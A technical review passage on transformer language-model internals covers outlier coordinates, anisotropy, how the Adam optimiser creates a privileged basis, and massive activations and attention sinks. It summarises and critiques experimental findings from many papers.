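The effect of standardising coordinates depends on the model and on the quantity measured. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) measured the share of the structure in the deepest layer that is due to part of speech. In Pythia-1.4B, this share was 0.086 with standardised coordinates and 0.124 with raw ones. In a model of similar size trained on the much smaller BabyLM corpus, it was 0.050 with standardised coordinates and 0.051 with raw ones.

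### Whether the model needs these coordinates

Coordinates that dominate cosine similarity can have little effect on a model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in one of the last four layers and measured the change in the predicted word probabilities with the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dominant coordinates changed the predictions very little. The mismatch was milder in BERT. Zeroing a dominant coordinate often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one, but the effect was much smaller than its share of the cosine would suggest.

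Other work from the same period seems to conflict with this. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for coordinates where LayerNorm's learned scale and constant were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half the layers, and found two in BERT-base. Setting the scales and constants at those coordinates to zero, 48 parameters in all, raised the model's loss on masked words from 2.30 to 4.53, while zeroing 48 random parameters raised it only to 2.32. Zeroing the corresponding parameters in RoBERTa raised its loss from 1.99 to 7.85.

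The two results are compatible because the interventions differ. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the same coordinates in all 12 layers. Disabling them only in BERT's last layer did not disrupt the model, and the damage grew as they included more of the earlier layers. A change in the last layer affects only the final step of prediction, while changes throughout the model also alter the input to every later layer.

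Normalisation probably adds to the damage. BERT normalises the residual stream after each layer, so removing a coordinate that accounts for much of a vector's length makes all the others larger. In the running example, replacing the 50 with 0 would roughly double the other 767 coordinates. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes this coupling in newer models. Every transformer in the study had a few coordinates 10 to 100 times larger than the median, and a small relative error in one of them disturbed all the others through the normalisation.

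A model can depend on a large coordinate that carries little information about the text, because its other weights are adjusted to the coordinate's presence. Experiments with fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, give some support to this. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled BERT's two coordinates after fine-tuning, scores on a set of language-understanding tasks fell by 9 to 44 points. When they disabled the coordinates before fine-tuning, scores were only 1 to 3 points below normal, so BERT could mostly do without them if it had a chance to adjust.

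Last-layer coordinates barely matter in GPT-2, but they do matter in most of the larger models tested. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In each model, they found between 4 and 38 last-layer coordinates whose typical value was among the most extreme 1% of all values. Zeroing all of these coordinates together reduced next-word accuracy by 5 to 19 percentage points in six models, but by less than half a point in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never reduced accuracy by more than 0.1 points. The difference from GPT-2 may be partly due to removing the coordinates together instead of one at a time.

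### The link to position

An early explanation tied the large coordinates to word order. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (Luo, Kulmizev and Mao, 2020) found that coordinate 557 was the smallest entry in 96.6% of BERT's hidden states, and coordinate 588 was the largest in all of RoBERTa's. The same coordinates stood out in the position embeddings, the learned vectors that these models add to the input to mark each token's place. These coordinates also had unusually large LayerNorm parameters, which could spread a peculiarity of one position to every token.

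Luo and colleagues then trained two copies of RoBERTa from scratch, one with position embeddings and one without. Only the copy with position embeddings developed an outlier coordinate, but the other copy was a very poor language model. Its perplexity, roughly the number of words it was choosing between at each gap, was 354, compared with 4.3 for the copy with position embeddings. It could not use word order at all, so the outlier may be missing because the model never learned most of what a normal one learns. Llama and Mistral add no position vectors to the residual stream, and Macocco and colleagues found outlier coordinates in both. Position embeddings may have produced the outliers in BERT and RoBERTa, but outliers can form without them.

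Setting the outliers to zero in the extracted vectors made both models' spaces nearly isotropic, as measured by average cosine. It also improved results on a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences by about one percentage point, and hardly affected the accuracy of simple classifiers trained on the vectors. Luo and colleagues noted that some anisotropy remained and did not dispute the explanation based on rare words.

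### Where the content is

If the largest values carry little information about content, that information must be elsewhere. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) looked for it in 17 models. For each of 27 contrasts, such as male and female or a verb and its past tense, they averaged the differences between the paired words' final hidden states to get a concept direction. They then ranked the directions of the hidden-state space by how strongly the model's output word vectors extend along them, and measured how far down the ranking they had to go to cover half of a concept direction's squared length.

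On average, they had to pass directions that hold 93% of the output vectors' total variance, compared with 76% for random directions, so concepts tend to avoid the dominant directions. The two Llama 3.2 models showed essentially no difference from random, and OLMoE showed the opposite pattern. Acharya and colleagues also report a score that is negative in all 17 models, but random directions score negative too, so the comparison with random is more reliable. Subtracting paired words might produce the effect by cancelling whatever the words share, but trained classifiers, which don't use subtraction, gave the same pattern in the two models where they worked.

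The evidence for the other half of the title is weaker. In six of eight models, a classifier identified a word's part of speech better from the top tenth of directions than from the bottom tenth, but only by 2 to 5 percentage points. In the other two, both Qwen2.5 models, the bottom tenth did better. The directions were ranked using the table of output vectors, not the variances of the hidden states or their coordinates. The result fits the idea that large coordinates carry little meaning but does not test that idea directly.

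In *Bag of Dims*, Nalagatla proposes that the sign of each coordinate carries content and its magnitude carries confidence. In one test, Nalagatla replaced every entry of the final hidden state with +1 or −1 according to its sign, then computed the next-word scores as usual. The model's original first choice stayed among the top five for 60% of prompts in Qwen3-32B and 93% in Mistral 7B. When the signs were shuffled, it was never among the top five.

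Some of this is expected. If a vector's entries are normally distributed around zero, the vector of their signs has a cosine of about 0.80 with the original, whatever the entries mean. If one entry is 50 and the rest have a variance of 1, that cosine drops to about 0.42. The sign test is therefore better evidence that predictions don't depend on a few huge magnitudes than that signs have a special role. Magnitudes are still useful, because the signs of the 800 largest entries recovered the model's top prediction better than the signs of all the entries.

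In another test, Nalagatla flipped the signs of the coordinates associated with a category of words while the model was running. The scores of words in the category fell sharply, while flipping equally many random coordinates had almost no effect. Forcing the category's coordinates to their expected signs also had no effect, which Nalagatla takes as proof that sign matters and magnitude doesn't. But most of those coordinates already had the expected sign, so the edit changed very little.

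Large means also cause problems for the sign method. A coordinate that averages 180 is positive on nearly every token, so its sign is uninformative. When searching for categories without labelled examples, Nalagatla had to subtract each coordinate's mean before taking signs, because coordinates whose sign rarely changes would otherwise have dominated the comparison.

### Telling a few coordinates from a cone

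Distinguishing the two views requires a test on individual coordinates, because removing the direction of the mean vector reduces the average cosine to about zero in both cases. Any mean vector lies along a single direction, however many coordinates it involves. If the mean is 50 in one coordinate and 0 in the others, deleting that coordinate lowers the average cosine from 0.76 to 0. If the mean is 1.8 in every coordinate, the average cosine stays at 0.76 after any five are deleted.

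In BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, the test mostly supports the view that a few coordinates create the anisotropy. Timkey and van Schijndel report that deleting five coordinates lowered the average cosine to 0.25 or less in every layer. That can't be true of GPT-2's input embeddings, where the average is 0.48 and the three largest coordinates supply only 16% of it. Deleting five would still leave about 0.35 or more, so the cone view is correct for those embeddings. In other layers, a remainder of up to 0.25 is also well above chance in 763 dimensions, so a weaker cone may remain after the outliers are deleted.

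The two views differ more about the shape of the anisotropy than about its cause. Gao and colleagues' argument that rare words push the model towards a shared direction works equally well if that direction lies along a single coordinate. Neither their argument nor the split of the cosine explains why the direction should line up with a coordinate.

For variance, the evidence from newer models is mixed. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared sentence vectors from 19 models. A single coordinate accounted for 41% of the variance in GPT-2 but less than 1% in ten of the others, most of which were trained specifically to compare sentences. The larger this share, the more other similarity measures outperformed cosine similarity. Removing the ten directions of greatest variance eliminated 87% of that advantage in the nine affected models, while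 removing ten random directions eliminated 10%.

*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest coordinate accounted for about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that values in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, and that one or two directions cover most of the variance in the layers where values are that large. In Llama-3-8B, the largest values are 30 to 40, and hundreds of directions are needed to cover most of the variance.

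These figures measure variance, so they don't show which coordinates account for the mean. Holmström and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.99 in both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B, which could come from three coordinates or from thousands. Splitting that average by coordinate would show which coordinates it comes from in either model, and this requires only a sample of hidden states.

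## The view that large coordinates are a side effect of training

One can rotate the whole residual stream without changing a transformer's output, so a component that all the hidden states share could point in any direction. If that direction were random, a component of length 50 would add only about 1.8 to a typical coordinate of a 768-dimensional stream, and it would be extremely unlikely to lie entirely along one coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel found something close to that in XLNet, so something in the model or its training must make the coordinate axes different from other directions.

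Axes set apart in this way form a privileged basis. The neurons of an MLP layer form one by design, but the axes of the residual stream do not.

### Measuring the effect with kurtosis

The question arose from a problem with quantisation, which engineers often use to save memory by rounding a model's numbers to a small set of levels. With 8 bits there are about 255 levels. If the largest value is 1,000, the levels are about 8 apart, and every value between −4 and 4 becomes zero. Tim Dettmers, who studied this problem, found that a few residual coordinates in large transformers have values up to 20 times larger than those in any other coordinate, and called them "emergent outliers".

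Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, asked why these values line up with coordinates at all. They measured the alignment with kurtosis, which they computed over the coordinates x_i of one token's vector and then averaged over many tokens:

kurtosis = average of (x_i − x̄)⁴ / (average of (x_i − x̄)²)²

Here x̄ is the average of the vector's coordinates. Numbers drawn from a normal distribution have a kurtosis of 3. So do the coordinates of a randomly oriented vector, because drawing every coordinate from the same normal distribution gives a random direction. If all of a model's features point in random directions, each hidden state is a sum of such vectors and should also have a kurtosis near 3. A much higher value means that a few coordinates are far larger than the rest. For example, if one coordinate is 50 and the other 767 have a variance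 of 1, the kurtosis is about 450. A random rotation lowers the kurtosis to about 3 without changing any length or angle.

The test works in one direction only, since a kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that the axes are ordinary. The maximum kurtosis is roughly the number of coordinates, so values from models of different widths are not comparable. Some papers subtract 3 and report "excess kurtosis", which is 0 for a normal distribution.

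### What Elhage and colleagues ruled out

The model in these experiments had 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value on at least one of about 131,000 test tokens. This criterion is loose, but the kurtosis was also far above 3, and it dropped to almost exactly 3 when Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated the same hidden states.

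LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause because it is the only operation on the residual stream that depends on the axes. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a normalisation that does not subtract the mean and has a single learned scale for the whole vector instead of one per coordinate. The model performed just as well, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed. He, Noci and colleagues later found outliers even with a normalisation that has no learned parameters (*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, 2024).

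Another possible cause was rounding error. Adding a small number to a very large one loses some of the small number's digits, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. If so, rotating a trained model should raise its loss. Elhage and colleagues multiplied every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream by a random rotation or its inverse. The loss, which was about 3.02, changed by much less than it does between training runs with different random seeds.

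Rounding could still matter during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the first, every layer read from and wrote to the residual stream through the same rotation, so the layers shared a set of axes that differed from the stream's. In the second, each read and each write had its own rotation. Both models learned as well as the original even though their residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, so transformers evidently don't need outlier coordinates to work well.

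In the model with a shared rotation, the heavy tails reappeared when Elhage and colleagues viewed the same vectors in the layers' axes. That model is mathematically the same as the ordinary one, except that it sums the residual stream in rotated coordinates. The outliers stayed with the axes of the weights, so rounding in those sums can't be the cause. In the model with independent rotations, the vectors had only slightly heavy tails when they reached the layers. A single layer seems to have a small effect, and the outliers become large when all the layers work in the same axes.

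The remaining candidate was the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. They had used Adam, which is the usual choice for language models and treats each stored weight separately. But they never trained a model with a different optimiser, and they said some unidentified mechanism might be responsible instead.

### How Adam depends on the axes

Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m of its gradient and v of its squared gradient, and changes the weight by

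−η m/(√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. If a weight's gradient is the same at every step, then m/√v is 1 or −1, and the weight moves by about η however large or small the gradient is.

Suppose two weights have steady gradients of 1 and 0.001. Gradient descent moves almost entirely along the first axis, while Adam moves diagonally, changing both weights by η. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, both components of the same gradient have a magnitude of about 0.71. Adam again moves equally along both axes, but this step points in almost exactly the same direction as gradient descent's. The loss and the starting point are the same in both cases, so the change in Adam's direction comes only from the choice of axes.

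*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) tested this on small matrix problems. Rotating the axes changed the matrix Adam learned by about a third of its size, while gradient descent gave the same matrix up to rounding error. Swapping axes or reversing their signs didn't change Adam's result. So Adam treats the axes differently from other directions but doesn't single out any particular axis, which is consistent with BERT and RoBERTa having their outliers in different coordinates.

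None of this explains why Adam would make a few coordinates huge, since steps of equal size could also make the coordinates more alike. One possible reason is that a weight with a tiny but steady gradient moves as fast under Adam as one with a large gradient, so it can keep growing even when this barely improves the loss. If so, a larger ε should limit the huge coordinates, because it slows the weights with the smallest gradients. He et al. raised ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ in a model with 125 million parameters, and kurtosis fell from 61 to 44. Their version of kurtosis uses each coordinate's typical size over many tokens, and is 1 when all coordinates are equally large. This effect is modest, and the exact mechanism is still unclear.

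### Changing the optimiser

In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained the same 12-million-parameter model twice on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum, which averages the gradient over recent steps. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. Both models reached the same loss, though gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps, so the difference in kurtosis is not due to one model being worse.

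This is strong evidence for a model of that size, but Caples and Neuhaus go too far in calling it conclusive. The two optimisers differ in more than their dependence on the axes, because Adam also adapts its step sizes, and that could matter in any set of axes.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, separated the two with an optimiser they call OrthoAdam. It picks a random rotation Q for each set of weights, keeps it fixed throughout training, and does the following at every step:

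1. Rotate the gradient: ḡ = Qg.
2. Update m and v using ḡ.
3. Compute Adam's step in the rotated axes: s̄ = m/(√v + ε), with the usual corrections to m and v for the first steps.
4. Rotate the step back, s = Qᵀs̄, and subtract ηs from the weights.

OrthoAdam adapts step sizes as Adam does, but along axes unrelated to the residual coordinates. In a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters, kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 3.0 with OrthoAdam, and perplexity was almost the same (26.6 and 26.8). Gradient descent with momentum gave a kurtosis of 5.0 and a perplexity of 25.3 after eight times as many steps.

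These models had two other modifications. One was a normalisation with a single learned scale. The other was "softmax-1", which adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax so that an attention head's weights can add up to less than one. Without these changes, OrthoAdam did much worse. With a separate scale for each coordinate, its kurtosis was 381, which is higher than Adam's 230 in the same model. Longer training runs show how the optimiser and the softmax interact, with kurtosis measured separately for the first token and the others:

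| Softmax | Optimiser | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, other tokens | Llama 2, first token | Llama 2, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Adam | 515 | 142 | 435 | 170 |
| Softmax-1 | Adam | 175 | 144 | 208 | 181 |
| Ordinary | OrthoAdam | 446 | 20 | 436 | 170 |
| Softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

All of these models have about 130 million parameters. In GPT-2, OrthoAdam removed most of the outliers on ordinary tokens but few of those on the first token. Softmax-1 reduced the outliers on the first token and had no effect on the others. These results suggest two separate problems, which is how Kaul and colleagues describe them. In the Llama 2 model, however, OrthoAdam without softmax-1 did not reduce the outliers, even on ordinary tokens. Its figures are so close to Adam's that the table may contain a mistake. If they are right, the two problems are connected. It is also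 unclear why the first token's large values stay aligned with coordinates under OrthoAdam.

Kaul and colleagues found the same benefit from the combination at a larger scale. In a GPT-2 model with 1.4 billion parameters, it reduced kurtosis on tokens after the first from 352 to 3.0 without worsening perplexity.

### Muon and the remaining sources of axis dependence

Some recent large models use an optimiser called Muon, which avoids Adam's dependence on the axes without random rotations. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), a variant of Muon trained Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Muon factors the averaged gradient of a whole weight matrix as UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values. It then changes the weights in proportion to UVᵀ, so every direction in the gradient gets a step of the same size. If we rotate the residual stream, U or V rotates with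 it, and so does the step.

Muon does little to reduce outliers when Adam still trains the embeddings, as is common. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam, 1,575 with Muon and Adam-trained embeddings, and 361 when Muon trained the embeddings too.

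They then made two more changes to the model in which Adam trained the embeddings. One gave the normalisation a single learned scale. The other added a learned matrix after the input embeddings and another before the output embeddings, which spread any outliers across the coordinates. Excess kurtosis fell to 67 with one change alone and to 703 with the other alone. With both, it was 0.04, and it stayed near zero when they extended training to a trillion tokens. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) cautions that the effect of Muon in this work must be separated from that of the architectural changes. The figures above partly separate the two, and they show that the architectural changes account for a large part of the drop in kurtosis.

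That is compatible with Elhage and colleagues' finding that changing the normalisation did nothing, provided that either Adam or a separate scale for each coordinate can produce outliers and one has to remove both. Elhage and colleagues kept Adam, which is enough to single out the coordinate axes. Park and colleagues replaced Adam in most of the model but at first kept the separate scales, which also single out the axes. OrthoAdam's failure with separate scales fits this explanation too.

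The optimiser SOAP is an exception. It runs Adam in rotated axes that it fits to the gradients during training. He and colleagues found that switching from Adam to SOAP lowered kurtosis from 61 to 5 and improved perplexity from 15.4 to 14.8 in a 125-million-parameter model with ordinary LayerNorm. Adam also doesn't always produce severe outliers. When the team removed the normalisation layers and made other changes to keep training stable, kurtosis stayed at 12 or below with every Adam setting they tried. *Beyond Outliers* (2025) measured the ratio of the largest value in a layer's input to the median, and found that a higher learning rate increased it for every optimiser tested. Muon had the lowest ratio.

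The axes are useful to Adam, which one might not expect if outliers are a side effect. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameters. When they rotated all of GPT-2's parameters together, training was 16% slower. Such a rotation mixes weights from different layers, whereas Elhage and colleagues rotated only the residual stream, which didn't make training worse. Adam probably benefits from some other feature of how a model stores its weights.

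### Removing outliers from a trained model

An optimiser that treats all directions alike has no particular tendency to create or remove outliers. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Muon with Adam for fine-tuning on eight benchmarks. Muon gave lower kurtosis on four, slightly higher kurtosis on two, and about the same on the other two. In *S2D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning the image-and-text model SigLIP2 with Muon left large outliers in place.

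Their alternative, selective spectral decay, targets the weights that produce the extreme values. A matrix with singular values σ_r and singular vectors u_r and v_r maps an input x to

Wx = Σ σ_r (v_r·x) u_r

so one can calculate how much of an extreme value comes from the few largest singular values. In one layer of SigLIP2, the top three accounted for 99% of the largest activation, compared with 19% in CLIP, an older model with the same architecture and less training. Chavan and colleagues conclude that outliers grow with the length of training, although the two models also differ in their data and training methods. During fine-tuning, they penalised the cubes of up to three of the largest singular values in the affected layers. The largest activation in that layer was 615 with the penalty and 1,166 without it, and accuracy at full precision was the same.

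These activations are inputs to the MLP's activation function, so they belong to neurons, not residual coordinates. Chavan and colleagues also tried the method on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. With 8-bit rounding, it raised accuracy on maths problems from 24.0% to 26.2%, but at full precision it lowered accuracy from 29.2% to 28.2%. They did not report whether the model's outliers shrank.

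Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025) argue in *TWEO* that outliers come from the weights and not from the data. A trained Qwen2.5-0.5B produced values above 1,000 even when given random noise, while an untrained copy stayed below 10 on real text. This shows that the trained weights can produce outliers without any special input, but the data may still have helped cause them, because the weights were learned from real text.

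Liang and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models with a penalty on large activations, the average of (|x_i|/3)⁴ over all residual coordinates. In the smallest model, the largest activation seen in training fell from 823 to 17, and perplexity improved from 20.0 to 18.7. So a model can also learn well without outliers when a penalty in the loss discourages them.

### The shared component is a separate question

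This work on optimisers explains why large values line up with coordinates, but not why hidden states would share a large component. Removing the outliers need not remove that component. For example, in the model that Elhage and colleagues trained with a shared rotation, the vectors have a kurtosis of 3 in the residual stream's axes and heavy tails in the layers' axes, but their average cosine similarity is the same in both, because rotation doesn't change angles.

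He and colleagues derived an equation that makes the distinction exact. Scale the hidden states so that the average squared coordinate is 1, and let K be their version of kurtosis. With d coordinates,

d·K + Σ_{i≠j} (E[x_i x_j])² = E[(h·h′)²]

The right side is the average squared dot product over all pairs of tokens h and h′, so it is large when hidden states resemble each other. The left side has one part for kurtosis and one for pairs of coordinates that are large together. When hidden states are similar, at least one of these parts must be large, but the equation doesn't determine which.

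The two clouds from the previous section, one with a mean of 50 in a single coordinate and the other with a mean of 1.8 in all 768, illustrate this. The right side is about 345,000 for both. In the first cloud, K is about 450 and accounts for all of that total. In the second, K is 1, and nearly all of the total comes from the pairs of coordinates.

With Adam, the shared component seems to appear mostly as high kurtosis. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, He and colleagues found that the layer with the most extreme kurtosis, at times over 1,000, also had the most similar hidden states, with an average similarity above 0.8. They found that kurtosis and similarity rose and fell together during training, and note that this link depends on whether the optimiser works coordinate by coordinate. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) applies the same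 equation to image models and argues that Adam concentrates the similarity in single coordinates while SOAP spreads it over many.

The penalty that Liang and colleagues used has the same limitation. For a component of length 50, the penalty is 768 times smaller if the component is spread evenly over 768 coordinates than if it lies in one. A model could therefore reduce the penalty by spreading out its mean vector without shortening it.

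Park and colleagues have released their outlier-free model, so anyone could measure the average cosine similarity between its hidden states. A high value would mean that the optimiser and the normalisation mainly determine the direction of the shared component. A value near zero would suggest that they also help create it.

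## The view that large constant activations do useful work

Outliers in an ordinary transformer may have a function, even though transformers can learn well without them. The most extreme outliers, called massive activations, occur in a few residual coordinates of a few tokens and are often thousands of times larger than a typical activation. They may let an attention head add almost nothing to a token when it has no useful information to contribute. Other coordinates are less extreme but large on most tokens, and in the last layer they seem to make the model predict common words by default.

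### The life cycle of a massive activation

Sun and colleagues tracked the three largest coordinate values through Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The values are ordinary in the first few layers, jump at one or two layers, stay almost constant through most of the model, and drop back near the end. In Llama 2 7B, the second of 32 MLP layers writes the extreme values, and the 31st cancels them by writing values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In between, the residual stream carries them through the middle layers, whose own contributions to these coordinates are 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

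The tokens that carry these values, called spike tokens, are almost always the first token of the text or a delimiter such as a full stop or a newline. The same few coordinates spike together, in nearly fixed proportions. A single value of 4,000 adds 40 to a coordinate's average over a 100-token prompt, so averages over prompts can mislead.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found the same sudden onset between layers 2 and 7 in ten models. Both papers identify layer 7 for Qwen3-8B. Shi and colleagues put the onset in Llama 3.1 8B at layer 6, but other researchers found it in the first or second layer of closely related models. The papers use different criteria for the onset, which may explain the difference.

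### The MLP layer as a quadratic amplifier

The jump is possible because a gated neuron's activation, SiLU(w_gate·x)(w_up·x), can grow with the square of its input. When z is large and positive, SiLU(z) is almost equal to z. For example, SiLU(5) is 4.97. If the gate readings are large and positive, each activation is therefore close to a plain product, (w_gate·x)(w_up·x). Let v_ki be the output weight from neuron i to residual coordinate k. The layer then adds this to coordinate k:

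y_k ≈ Σ_i v_ki (w_gate,i·x)(w_up,i·x) = xᵀS_k x

S_k is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights. For the coordinates that spike in Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that one eigenvalue of S_k, λ, is far larger than all the others. If s is the corresponding eigenvector, with length 1, then

y_k ≈ λ(s·x)²

RMSNorm gives x a length of √d, so s·x is √d·cos θ, where θ is the angle between s and x. The result is

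y_k ≈ λ·d·cos²θ

The last line of Sun and colleagues' derivation is λ√d·cos θ, which seems to be missing a square and should probably be λd·cos²θ. In Llama 2 7B, the residual stream has d = 4,096 coordinates. For an input in a random direction, cos²θ averages 1/4,096, so the output averages λ. If cos θ is 0.9, the output is about 3,300λ with the square and 58λ without it.

The spiking coordinates spike together because they all have nearly the same s. The sizes of their spikes stay in fixed proportion, set by the ratios between their values of λ. The amplifier works only for inputs along +s. An input along −s would give the same square, but it would also make the gate readings negative, and SiLU would reduce the activations to almost zero.

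Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, tested the assumption that SiLU leaves the gate readings almost unchanged. The cosine similarity between all the layer's readings before and after SiLU was 0.97 in Llama 2 7B but 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They judged that, of six models, only Llama 2 7B came close to meeting the assumption. Even when the assumption fails, the output can still grow quadratically, because SiLU removes the neurons with negative readings and the sum runs over the rest. Mao and colleagues prove this for the case where one input coordinate grows and the others stay fixed. The output then approaches a fixed vector times the square of that coordinate.

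Mao and colleagues argue that a single coordinate of the normalised input triggers the spike in the layer's output. In one example from Llama-3.2-1B, coordinate 894 is 8.8 for the first token, every other coordinate is below 2 in absolute value, and the output reaches about 400. To test this, they gave the layer random inputs and moved the largest random value to coordinate 894. This produced massive activations, but moving the value to either of two other coordinates did not.

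Almost all of the effect of coordinate 894 passes through one neuron, 1417. In the other five models, the corresponding effect passes through two or three neurons with very similar output weights. A massive activation in the residual stream can therefore start as an extreme activation of a single neuron, which would respond strongly to the first word, whatever it was.

### Why almost any first token spikes

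Sun and colleagues tested each vocabulary item from seven models in first position. Between 98.4% and 99.9% became spike tokens, although they rarely did so later in a text. The spike therefore depends much more on a token's position than on its meaning.

The first token can attend only to itself, so the softmax gives it a weight of 1 in every head. The attention layer therefore multiplies the token's normalised vector by a fixed matrix. A given first token gets the same output in every prompt, and training can shape the matrix so that this output points towards s.

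This doesn't fully explain why 32,000 different tokens all end up near s. Their vectors presumably share a component that the matrix turns towards s. The exceptions fit this idea, since they are mostly rare characters from scripts with little training text, and their embeddings are still close to their starting values. But later tokens should have the shared component too, and averaging over several tokens would preserve it. Something else must keep later tokens from spiking, and Sun and colleagues' explanation doesn't include it.

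Delimiters reach the same state in a different way. The embeddings of full stops and newlines are nearly parallel to the vector of RMSNorm's learned scales, so after RMSNorm they are longer than those of other tokens. In the early layers, many heads at a delimiter then attend mostly to the delimiter itself, whatever came before it. The delimiter is therefore processed almost like a first token, which can attend only to itself.

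Shi and colleagues found that the learned scales also matter just before the spike. In Qwen3-4B, the normalisation in front of the seventh MLP layer enlarges the first token far more than the others, because the first token's large coordinates coincide with large scales. Removing this normalisation made the spike much smaller. When they removed the MLP layer instead, elevated values still appeared but faded in later layers.

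### From spikes to attention sinks

RMSNorm shrinks a spike token's vector to an ordinary length before it enters an attention layer. Suppose two of the vector's 4,096 coordinates are 2,000 and −1,000, and the rest are about 1 in size. Its length is about 2,237, and RMSNorm rescales it to 64. The two large values become about 57 and −29, and the others shrink to about 0.03. Another spike token with the same proportions comes out almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.999, even if its other coordinates are completely different. Sun and colleagues found that spike tokens in Llama 2 7B pointed in various directions before the layer that creates the spikes, and in nearly the same direction after it.

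Each attention head computes the spike token's key from this vector, so the key is almost the same in any text. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens match this key better than they match the keys of other ordinary tokens. The spike token then receives most of the head's attention whatever the text is about, which makes it an attention sink.

An attention sink can be useful because a head's attention weights must add up to one, even when no token is relevant. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, describe attending to a sink as a way of doing approximately nothing, because the sink's value vector is close to zero. If a head puts 95% of its attention on a token with a value vector of zero, its output comes only from the other tokens, which share the remaining 5% of the weight.

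Trained models depend heavily on their sinks. A model can save memory by attending only to a window of recent tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that when researchers tried this, perplexity rose by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens left the window. Keeping four of those tokens permanently available brought it back down.

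Mao and colleagues tested whether the spike produces the sink. In Llama-3.2-1B, the first token receives 89% of the attention in the layer after the spike. They overwrote coordinate 894 of the first token's input to the MLP layer with a range of values. With values of −7.5 and below, the first token's share fell to about 46%, and the massive activations disappeared. The first token would receive some of that 46% even without a sink, because early tokens have few others to attend to. In a ten-token sentence, uniform attention would give it 29%.

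The same experiment suggests that coordinate 894 isn't the whole explanation. The sink stayed at full strength for every value from −2.5 upwards, including 0, yet ordinary tokens with values near 0 or 1 don't spike. Either other coordinates of the first token also help trigger the spike, or a much smaller spike is enough for a sink.

Spikes and sinks also coincide less closely in some newer designs. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examined models that combine ordinary attention with linear attention, which takes less compute. When the tokens in a layer were ranked by activation size, sink tokens ranked lower and less consistently than in models that use only ordinary attention.

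### Training models without spikes

To find out whether sinks need spikes, Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, varying the architecture and training settings. They report training on 100 billion tokens, but the settings they list (5,000 steps of 2 million tokens) come to 10 billion. In the table, the sink ratio is the share of heads in which one token in the first half of a 64-token text gets more than 30% of the attention on average.

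| Change to the baseline | Peak value | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each layer's output | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| The same, but normalising attention inputs only for queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |
| Gate on each head, computed from the current hidden state | 186 | 6.4% | 10.1 |
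| Gate on each head, same for all inputs | 1,884 | 41.3% | 10.1 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 5,120 | 42,365 | 8.0% | 10.1 |

Normalising a layer's output limits how much the layer can add to the residual stream at once. This reduced the peak value by 86% in one version and 98% in the other, while the sink ratio hardly changed. DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately, so a huge coordinate can't make the others small, and a spike can't turn different tokens into the same vector. The model with DynamicTanh had more sinks than the baseline, usually on the first token, so sinks can form without massive activations. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between repeated runs, so the small differences in perplexity may be noise.

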